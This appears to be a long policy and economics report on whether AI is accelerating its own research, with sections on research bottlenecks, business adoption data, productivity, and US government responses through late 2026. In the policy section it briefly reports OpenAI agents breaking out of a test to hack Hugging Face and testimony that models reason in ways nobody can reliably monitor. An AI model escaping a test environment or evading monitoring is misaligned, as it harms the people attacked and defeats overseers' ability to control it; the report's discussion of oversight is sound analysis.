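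One reply is that researchers short of compute can run smaller experiments, but this works poorly for improvements that help only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. A small test would miss most of its benefit. Past estimates of software progress may also credit algorithms with gains that appeared only because companies kept building larger models.

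Davidson thinks this bias is small, because companies probably compare each new model with a fairly recent one. In another invented example, the usual method shows a gain of 3.3 times, and holding compute fixed reduces it to 2.5. That would still lower *λ*/*β* by about a quarter, enough to bring a ratio of 1.2 below the threshold even if only labor mattered. Companies might also find more methods that work at small scale if they had a reason to look.

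Some experiments are slow however many chips a company has. If a full-scale test takes three months, a company can run only four in succession each year, whether it has a hundred researchers or a million. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July paper in which the economist Phil Trammell argued that limits on parallel work could delay a takeoff even after AI automates research. This is a better argument for a delay than for a permanent limit, since researchers can learn a good deal from shorter tests in the meantime.

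Data could be another limit. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Cunningham and colleagues reply that filtering out bad text probably helps only once, but that AI could help design new training tasks without such a clear limit. These tasks should be easiest to design in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. They therefore think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could keep speeding up AI research even if AI spread slowly through the economy.

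A narrow speed-up could also stall. If the low-level code that runs a model's calculations already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double that code's speed. Other parts of training would then limit how fast training could go.

Research judgment may be the hardest part to automate, and METR's investigators found none of the AI-designed tests useful. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would score better, sometimes more accurately than human experts. But choosing between two ideas is much easier than deciding what a laboratory should work on for a year. If people still have to make such decisions, the pace of research will be limited, though it will be far faster than today's if AI does everything else.

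Whitfill and Cunningham don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming. As long as compute keeps growing quickly, the bottlenecks are better reasons to expect progress to settle at a faster pace than to expect it to return to the old one. In a small 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute (software efficiency times training compute) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. Both groups answered before this year's evidence appeared.

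### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

If progress stays at twice its old pace, that would suggest the speed-up is leveling off. The pace would have to keep rising, and by more than extra compute can explain, for the speed-up to be compounding.

| Observation | Favors compounding | Favors leveling off |
|---|---|---|
| Time for software efficiency to double again | Keeps shrinking, even when research compute grows no faster | Settles, or rises and falls with the supply of chips |
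| Research gain per index point | Rises well above 15 percent | Stays near 9 percent or falls |
| Companies' research spending | A growing share goes to running AI researchers | A growing share goes to experiments |
| Kinds of work that improve | Choosing research problems improves as fast as coding | Gains stay where a program can check the answer |

Outsiders can already test whether progress is accelerating. In April, Epoch AI compared how well straight lines and hyperbolic curves, which steepen toward a fixed date, predicted scores that the researchers had held back. Repeating this with 2027 data would show whether progress is still accelerating or has settled at a faster but constant rate. The spending figures would have to come from companies. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute, and Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect such data confidentially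 if companies won't publish it.

Measuring pretraining loss alone would miss some of the progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 respectively on a measure of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. If it does, it will be most useful to know how many of the breakthroughs AI found.

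Deliberate restraint could make the results harder to interpret. Pachocki has proposed that companies stop at agreed levels of loss until they can monitor their models better. If they do, slower progress will not be evidence of a bottleneck unless they also disclose how much research they chose to hold back.

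## How fast businesses are adopting AI and what they gain

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, and about four in ten American workers use it for their jobs. But AI-assisted work takes up only about 5 percent of working hours, and most executives see no effect yet on productivity or employment. Over the same period, AI agents have become far better at finishing whole freelance projects.

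### Why estimates range from a fifth to nine in ten

The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, asking whether they have used AI in the last two weeks in "any of its business functions." According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share saying yes rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 25 percent a year later.

Other counts vary widely. A fifth of EU businesses with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, according to figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, reported in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The share ranged from 5 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure with one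 from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figure with a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey and with payment records from Ramp, a corporate card provider.

| Survey or data | Whose AI use | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU businesses with 10 or more employees | Using AI technologies | 20% |
| Census Bureau, November 2026 | US businesses with employees | Any use in the last two weeks | 25% |
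| Ramp, September 2026 | US businesses in Ramp's payment data | Paying for an AI product that month | 56% |
| Survey in four countries, early 2026 | Firms, as their executives describe them | Active use | 69% |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | US firms, weighted by number of employees | Any AI use at the firm | 78% |
| McKinsey, mid-2026 | Organizations in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

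Part of the gap arises because a few large firms employ most people. Suppose one firm with 910 employees uses AI and nine firms with 10 employees each don't. Then 10 percent of the firms use AI, but 91 percent of the employees work at a firm that does. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up about 1 percent of businesses and provide 56 percent of jobs. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averaged six Census surveys up to early October and found that 41 percent of these large firms used AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent of firms with fewer than 50 employees.

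Allen thinks the Census Bureau's AI adoption figure for late 2025 was 18 percent and the Atlanta Fed's was 78 percent mainly because the surveys differ in who and what they count. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weighted the Bureau's own answers by employment for nearly the same months, and the figure rose only to 32 percent. Weighting therefore explains about 14 points of the 60-point gap. Much of the rest may come from the other causes Allen lists. The Atlanta Fed asks senior leaders, who may know more about AI use than whoever fills in the Census form but may also feel pressure to report some. Census respondents may think the Bureau is asking only about substantial use.

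The share of firms that report using AI also depends on how the question is worded. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services," and about 10 percent of firms said yes. Asking about any business function immediately raised the figure to about 18 percent, and more than doubled it among manufacturers. In October 2026, because of an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI. The share went from 24.6 to 24.2 and then to 25 percent, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

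People also mistake one sample for the whole economy. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes Ramp's result as "more than half of all businesses," although it covers only businesses in Ramp's own payment data. McKinsey's sample leans toward large organizations, with more than a third of respondents working for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue.

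Trends within a single survey are more reliable than comparisons between surveys, and the Census survey shows steady growth in AI use. Firms now predict this growth well. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it by the second quarter of 2026, according to a government study reported by TechInformed.

### Many users, few hours

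The Census survey counts a clinic that uses AI to draft one letter the same as a clinic that uses it for every diagnosis. That may help explain why 27.6 percent of American health care and social assistance businesses reported using AI in early October, slightly more than businesses as a whole. When Narayanan and Kapoor use hospitals as an example of slow adoption, they are referring to decisions that could seriously harm a patient. The Census question doesn't separate those decisions from paperwork.

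Surveys of workers give a better idea of how much people use AI on the job. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* reports on a regular survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. In August 2026, 40.5 percent of workers used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, for their jobs. They spent 5.3 percent of all work hours using it, and workers estimated that it saved time equal to 2.1 percent of work hours.

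These figures don't show clear growth from the year before. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the share of workers was 40.7 percent in November 2025 and 45.2 percent in May 2026, when the share of hours was 6.3 percent. The August fall is a single reading and could be chance. Still, the models improved a great deal over those nine months, and workers' use of them didn't clearly increase.

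Other surveys give different figures for how many workers use AI at all. A Federal Reserve survey from October 2025 found that one in four used generative AI on the job, according to The Washington Times (2026). In February 2026, Gallup found that half used AI of any kind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. A month later, the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) found that 55 percent of workers had used it for at least one of 11 tasks.

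Survey results are much closer for frequent use. In the Census survey, 24 percent of people who had used AI at work had done so every day in the last week, or about 13 percent of all workers. The survey behind the Harvard tracker had found 12 percent four months earlier. About 38 percent of workers in the Census survey and 35 percent in the Harvard tracker's survey had used AI at work at least once in the last week. The "half of workers" in headlines therefore includes many people who rarely use AI.

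The tracker's figures also imply that workers save 28 percent of their time on tasks when they use AI. They spent 5.3 of every 100 working hours on AI-assisted work that would otherwise have taken about 7.4 hours. The saving averages 50 minutes per 40-hour week across all workers, and about two hours among those who use AI. These are workers' own estimates, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged how much time AI saved them. Workers may also use the time they save for something less useful.

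The median expert on the LEAP panel expected AI to assist with 18 percent of work hours in 2030. To reach that level, the current share would have to more than triple in about four years.

According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80 percent of occupations. But use reaches at least half of workers in only 40 percent of occupations, and for fewer than 3 percent of job tasks. In the research paper of the same name, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow" and note that people who do very similar work differ a lot in whether they use AI. They would differ less if AI's abilities were the only limit. Habits, training and employers' rules probably matter as well.

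AI companies' records of what customers ask for are another source of data. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that in 77 percent of business use through its programming interface, customers handed a task over to Claude instead of working through it in conversation. Such records don't depend on anyone's memory, but they cover only one company's customers. Bick and colleagues add that analyses of chat logs tend to sort conversations into generic activities common to many occupations, which makes it hard to tell whose job is changing.

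The company data also point to a weakness in measuring adoption by hours. The worker survey counts the hour an accountant spends with a chatbot, but it may count almost nothing when an agent reconciles the accounts overnight, because no worker spends time with AI. As firms move from chatbots to agents, the share of hours workers spend with AI could stay flat while AI does more of the work.

### Whole projects, same company

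The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, gave agents real projects in fields such as architecture, video and game development, and had people judge the results. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

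The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, while the share of American businesses using AI rose by less than half. One reason is that freelance projects suit an agent, because the client has already separated the job from the company's other work, written a brief, collected the files and decided what to ask for. Most employees' jobs instead depend on colleagues, approvals and knowledge that nobody has written down.

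Checking an agent's work also takes up much of the gain. Suppose a firm pays freelancers $500 per project, and it tries an agent first and hires a freelancer only when the agent fails. If the agent succeeds 41.3 percent of the time, the firm saves about $207 in freelancers' fees per project. But if someone who costs $50 an hour needs three hours to check the agent's work, checking costs $150, which leaves only $57 for the agent and any profit. At a 90 percent success rate, $300 would be left. A firm could reasonably ignore agents at today's success rate and adopt them quickly after another year of progress.

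Even a firm that replaced all its freelancers would have changed only its suppliers. It could keep its departments, contracts and software, much as early factories kept their shafts and belts when they bought an electric motor. New firms, by contrast, can organize themselves around agents from the start. This may be slightly visible in the Census figures, where 23.3 percent of firms with one to four employees use AI, compared with 21.1 percent of firms with five to nine. Allen mentions new business formation as a possible reason for high use among the smallest firms, but the data don't show whether that is the cause.

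### What has happened to jobs

Denmark provides the best early baseline, because its official records link workers to their employers, pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) combines these records with surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots could answer questions and draft text but couldn't carry out a day's work, so the result can't be used to predict the effects of agents.

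Later surveys of firms found much the same. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. In the winter of 2025–26, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment in the previous six months. According to Tabarrok, 2.3 percent reported an increase, 2 percent a decrease and 95.7 percent no change. The answers had been almost the same two years earlier.

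Surveys that count firms can hide job losses, because a company that cuts 1,000 positions counts the same as one that adds a single position. A manager who would have hired two graduates this year but hired none might also truthfully report that employment hasn't changed. If AI replaces beginners first, the effect should appear in young workers' employment before it appears in firms' answers.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analyzed American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations didn't fall similarly. The comparison controlled for changes that affected a whole firm, such as a bad year for sales, so those can't explain the result.

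Firms might still have cut back on young programmers for reasons other than AI. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, argued to a Chinese business news outlet that technology companies hired too many people during and after the pandemic and now use AI as an excuse for layoffs (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). Overhiring could explain a fall in junior programming jobs, but it would be a poor explanation for similar falls in occupations that never had a hiring boom.

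In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but that its effects on the labor market as a whole are small and mixed. They expect most of the transition to come later.

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to have modest effects. They predicted that over the next three years it would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent, less than half a percent a year, and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Employees predicted that it would raise employment by 0.5 percent. Both groups answered before the agents of late 2026 came out, so their forecasts may be out of date.

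### Building AI and using it

So far, AI has affected the American economy mostly through what companies spend on it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centers. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. But about 1 percentage point of that went to imported equipment, which adds nothing to American GDP. After allowing for indirect effects such as higher interest rates, Furman estimates that the buildout has raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the stock market boom that came with it.

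The simulation behind the 0.3 percent figure covers the effects of building data centers but leaves out any productivity gains from the AI that runs in them. Furman sees signs of such gains but calls them "debatable and not large." In July, Furman guessed that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total to American productivity since 2019, when productivity grew an average of 2.1 percent a year.

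Others are more optimistic. American productivity growth picked up in 2025, and Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that AI's gains had begun. In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that newly revised national figures showed signs of AI's effect, after earlier figures had shown none. But Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise mostly reflects causes older than generative AI, and Mihov points out that productivity growth slowed again in 2026. A year or two of national data can't settle the question, because productivity figures fluctuate and statisticians often revise them.

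Surveys of individual firms avoid some of these problems. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report that American executives believe AI has raised their firms' productivity, but that the measured gains are smaller than executives perceive. The gains seem to come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs, which could help explain why so few firms report job losses.

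### The productivity J-curve

A new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it, a pattern that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) called the *productivity J-curve*. To benefit from AI, a firm has to redesign its processes, retrain staff and organize its data. This work is an investment, because it costs money now and pays off later, but national statistics miss much of it. They mostly count investment in things that firms buy, such as machines and software.

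Productivity statistics can understate progress while a firm reorganizes around AI and overstate it afterwards. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $100 of output an hour, and the firm moves 10 of them to redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to $90 an hour while hours worked stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. The redesign work is valuable, but the statistics don't count it. A year later the 10 employees return to their old jobs, and the new process raises everyone's output by 5 percent. Output is now $105 an hour, so measured productivity has risen almost 17 percent from its low point, although the true improvement is only 5 percent.

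After correcting for uncounted investment connected with computers, software and research, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than official figures showed.

According to Furman, most firms haven't begun to use AI on a large scale. Some have hired people to work out how to use it but haven't yet benefited, and perhaps 10 percent have worked it out and gained a lot. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent as the others catch up, and rejects the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Growth of 2.5 percent would still be a big change, since output per hour would double in 28 years instead of 47.

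The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret, because they are to be expected whether AI is about to raise productivity or never will. One way to tell is to compare the firms that adopted AI earliest with similar firms that waited. If the J-curve explains the weak figures, the early adopters should already be pulling ahead, and their lead should grow. If they have reorganized and still show no advantage after several years, the J-curve will no longer be a credible explanation.

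### How the two camps read the same figures

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed the difference between how many people use AI and how much they use it. An early round of the survey behind the Harvard tracker had found that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The latest figure of 5.3 percent is higher but still fits their view that firms take decades to change. The Remote Labor Index also fits this view, since AI's abilities rose sharply and firms did not change to match.

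The tracker's researchers instead emphasize speed, calculating that generative AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this kind of comparison because computers were expensive and a chatbot can be free. They would expect people to try the cheaper product sooner, however useful it was.

*AI 2027* also predicted slow adoption at this stage, so all of these figures are consistent with it. On this view, a rising Remote Labor Index and flat working hours show that institutions are slow, and are no reason to think the models will stop improving.

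They are right that slow adoption elsewhere is weak evidence about AI companies. Suppose the leading companies employ 20,000 American researchers and engineers, out of a workforce of about 160 million. If AI made each of them ten times as productive, average productivity across the workforce would rise by only about 0.1 percent, too little for any of the surveys or national statistics to detect. Slow adoption would be stronger evidence if AI companies needed sales to ordinary firms to fund their research and those sales were disappointing, but AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost anyone predicted.

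Fast growth in users is equally weak evidence that AI is transforming the economy. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by mid-2025, but that more than 70 percent of their messages had nothing to do with work. In the Census Bureau's March survey, 30 percent of workers who had used AI on the job hadn't used it in the last week. Firms handing whole processes over to AI and changing their staffing and budgets to match would be much better evidence than further growth in users.

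## How governments describe AI

Most governments describe AI as an economic technology that their countries need to adopt quickly. In the United States, however, some members of Congress have begun to write bills about AI that helps build its own successor. None of those bills has become law, and the White House still relies on voluntary promises from companies. The terms officials use for AI don't reliably show what they believe about it. In September 2026, for example, President Donald Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, then ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence."

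### Growth and social problems

Governments were deciding what AI is for well before ChatGPT. *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?* (Ulnicane, 2022) examines 49 policy documents that governments, international organizations, consultancies and think tanks in the EU and the United States published from 2016 to 2018. Ulnicane looked for two rival framings. In one, technology exists to make the economy grow and keep the country competitive, so the government should fund research and train skilled workers. In the other, it exists to help with problems such as disease and climate change, so the government should steer it toward them and give the public a say.

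Ulnicane set out to study the controversy between these framings but found none. The documents mention both goals side by side without discussing whether they conflict. In a single 2018 paper, the European Commission promised that AI would help fight climate change and warned that European industry "cannot miss the train." A 2016 White House report repeated a forecast that by 2035 AI could double annual economic growth in the countries studied.

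Both framings treat AI as a tool and differ only on its purpose. They fit the normal technology view, and neither has an obvious place for AI that improves itself. They are also easy to combine, since a subsidy for AI in hospitals can serve both growth and health. A limit on how fast AI may improve is much harder to combine with a growth policy because it delays the products that would bring growth.

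The study is weak evidence about what officials think today. It covers documents rather than decisions, and Ulnicane asked only about AI's purpose, although the documents also discuss risk and security. Still, Ulnicane's point that putting competitiveness first is as much a political choice as putting social goals first applies to the current debate, in which officials often present growth policy as the neutral default.

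### From "promise and peril" to a race

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 began with AI's potential for both "promise and peril." It required developers to tell the government about any training run that used more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. The models it covered included those that might evade human control through deception. The order applied to models based on their likely capability, whether or not anyone had sold or used them.

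Computing power turned out to be a rough guide to capability. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the order would not have covered them unless officials had lowered the threshold.

Congress took a more cautious line. In May 2024, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios" after more familiar risks to jobs and national security. That December, a House task force adopted principles that included regulating AI sector by sector and taking an incremental approach, according to CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024). An incremental approach works less well if the technology changes a great deal between one session of Congress and the next, because officials have less time to notice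 and correct their mistakes.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. In June, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing whose transcript is titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (2025). A month later, the administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which describes a race for global dominance. The plan describes slow adoption, particularly in large, established organizations, as a bigger obstacle than any shortage of models.

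That diagnosis resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's, but they want governments to invest in resilience, while the plan mainly proposed removing regulations. The plan also went beyond business uses of AI, calling for research on controlling AI systems and for government tests of the most advanced models for national security risks.

In August 2025, after the disappointing release of GPT-5, two White House advisers said the argument about rapid takeoff was over. David Sacks wrote that "doomer narratives" had been wrong because the leading model had not improved itself and left the others behind, and the best models were instead clustering at similar levels. Sriram Krishnan wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was now "effectively proven wrong."

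The clustering was fair evidence that no company was pulling far ahead of the others in 2025. It was weak evidence about whether AI could speed up research, because three companies that all doubled their pace would stay level. It also came too early to refute the best-known forecast of a takeoff, which was for 2027. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. This suggests that the advisers reached their conclusion too early, though it doesn't prove that a takeoff is coming.

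Meanwhile, some lawmakers were working on national rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The draft became the FRONTIER Act in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would have required audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. Its sponsors promised that these requirements would not undermine American innovation, so the bill combined concern about catastrophe with the language of competitiveness even before the autumn's alarm.

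### The turn of autumn 2026

In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In early August, the administration introduced a voluntary pre-release security review for advanced models, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). The review's terms were still unclear in mid-September.

Congress paid much closer attention to AI after September 8, when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up equity to leave. Two current employees publicly agreed with his warning. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action.

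On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay on slowing down AI, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found much less agreement about what the law should say. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared those talks would let the industry police itself.

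On September 14, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing on tests of advanced AI, Chinese access to chips, and cyberattacks on infrastructure. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private, bipartisan session for September 16 with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Stan notes in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) that no one from a leading AI company was on the program. All three speakers took the danger seriously, so senators who relied on that session alone would have heard a narrower range of opinion than any of the large expert surveys found.

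House Speaker Mike Johnson said on September 13 that rushed regulation would make the United States lose the AI race to China. The next day, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, Saxena reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

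Several Republicans doubted big tech companies' motives for warning about AI. In interviews that Prior collects in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026), Representative Troy Downing pointed out that any executive "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work at his own company, and concluded that "there's something else going on there." Representative Brad Knott suspected big businesses of using government to suppress smaller competitors.

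Downing's argument is a good reason to ask the companies for proof, but it doesn't show that they are insincere. A company can want a limit on everyone and still refuse to stop alone, just as a country can want a disarmament treaty and keep its weapons until others sign. The argument also doesn't apply to Coxon, who had no company to stop and lost money by speaking out. Obernolte, who chairs the House AI task force, disagreed with his colleagues. He said recent incidents were "warning shots" and that Congress should act before AI had its own Chernobyl.

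### A hoax called Super Intelligence

On September 29, Trump and AI executives signed an accord at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding," but no law enforces it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. According to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), Trump also issued an executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies. In US government documents, the term can now mean anything from a hypothetical machine that outthinks humanity to everyday software that writes advertisements.

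Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized the industry's warnings in an interview on October 3. "This alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community, that's not leadership," he said, according to Stan's *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (2026). Asked about executives who wanted regulation, Bessent said they should slow down, and added that the United States couldn't lose its lead to China.

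The criticism fits Coxon's warning better than Amodei's essay, which came with a plan. It also seems inconsistent with the administration's own plans. The United States intended to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents, and Bessent had discussed rogue agents with China's vice premier in September. Trump said around the same time, though, that he didn't want an AI safety deal with China. Bessent evidently took some of the dangers seriously but wanted the companies to pay for managing them.

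The next day Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that its leaders warned companies against reporting incidents late, but that the task force didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. The leaders asked the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity, biological risks, and "model control and accountability." The third topic gives the advisers a reason to examine AI that acts against its makers' wishes, which Trump had dismissed a month earlier.

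By December the task force had secured some deadlines from the six companies that signed the accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic). The companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce plans for technical controls by December 31. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards by January 31 and to aim for a review by an independent board committee. The promises remain voluntary, and as Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore keep every promise on time before any auditor reaches a conclusion.

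### Two accounts in one hearing

On September 30, a Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census held the Senate's fullest public discussion of AI agents that autumn. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes testimony from both sides of the larger disagreement about where AI is heading.

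Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organization Apollo Research, told senators that companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. Kokotajlo described companies putting AI in charge of building AI. Hobbhahn also said that at least one model already reasoned partly in a form people couldn't fully understand, and that nobody had a reliable way to monitor such systems.

Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security company Dragos, gave an account much closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's. In his experience, AI was making known attacks on industrial equipment faster and easier, but not necessarily creating new ones. He described an attacker who used AI to try thousands of password combinations against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette warned that many smaller American utilities lack the staff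 and money to watch their networks.

The two accounts led to different advice. Hobbhahn wanted independent evaluations while companies develop and use their models, and Gaudette wanted better information-sharing and a clear federal contact during attacks. A government could follow both, because helping utilities protect themselves wouldn't prevent inspections of AI companies.

Senators disagreed mainly about China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued that China wouldn't pause if America did. Gary Peters, a Democrat, also worried about falling behind. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, asked why a government that tightly controls the internet would let rogue agents run loose in its own economy. Gallego's point is a good reason to expect China to want control over AI, but it doesn't show that China would accept the same limits as the United States, or that either country could check whether the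 other was following them.

### What would trigger each proposal

By early December, the main proposals in Washington differed in how they treated AI and in what had to happen before the government acted. The second column of the table is inferred from what each proposal would do.

| Proposal | AI treated as | What triggers action | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A product that could cause a catastrophe | An advanced model that evaluation finds dangerous | Trahan's bill, not law; no formal Republican backer |
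| MONITOR Act | A product that needs a license | A developer's wish to release an advanced model | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | A system that may help to build its successor | Use inside or outside the company; capabilities growing too fast | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Sanders's bill | A danger that no safeguard makes acceptable | Any attempt to build superintelligence | Unveiled September 23; not law |
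| Senator Josh Hawley's liability plan | A product whose maker or user may be reckless | Harm that has already happened | Announced September 29; not law |
| Joint select committee | A research process that Congress doesn't yet oversee | Creation of the committee, which could then propose action | Think tank proposal; Congress hasn't adopted it |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte's name isn't on it, although Trahan is still talking to him.

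MONITOR's trigger suits products better than self-improving AI, because a model could help design its successor for months before the company asks to release it. The SAFE AI Act covers that case, because government evaluators inside the companies would test models before any internal use. It would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

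Such a limit would be hard to enforce. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up varied widely with the method used, so a company could plausibly deny that it had broken a rule against doubling its pace. The bill also allows limits on inputs, including computing power. Inputs are easier to count, but limiting computing power alone would still let companies speed up through better methods, which have driven much of their recent progress.

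Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it on January 1, 2027, most of its measures would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but would not yet have the evaluators to judge when a halt was necessary.

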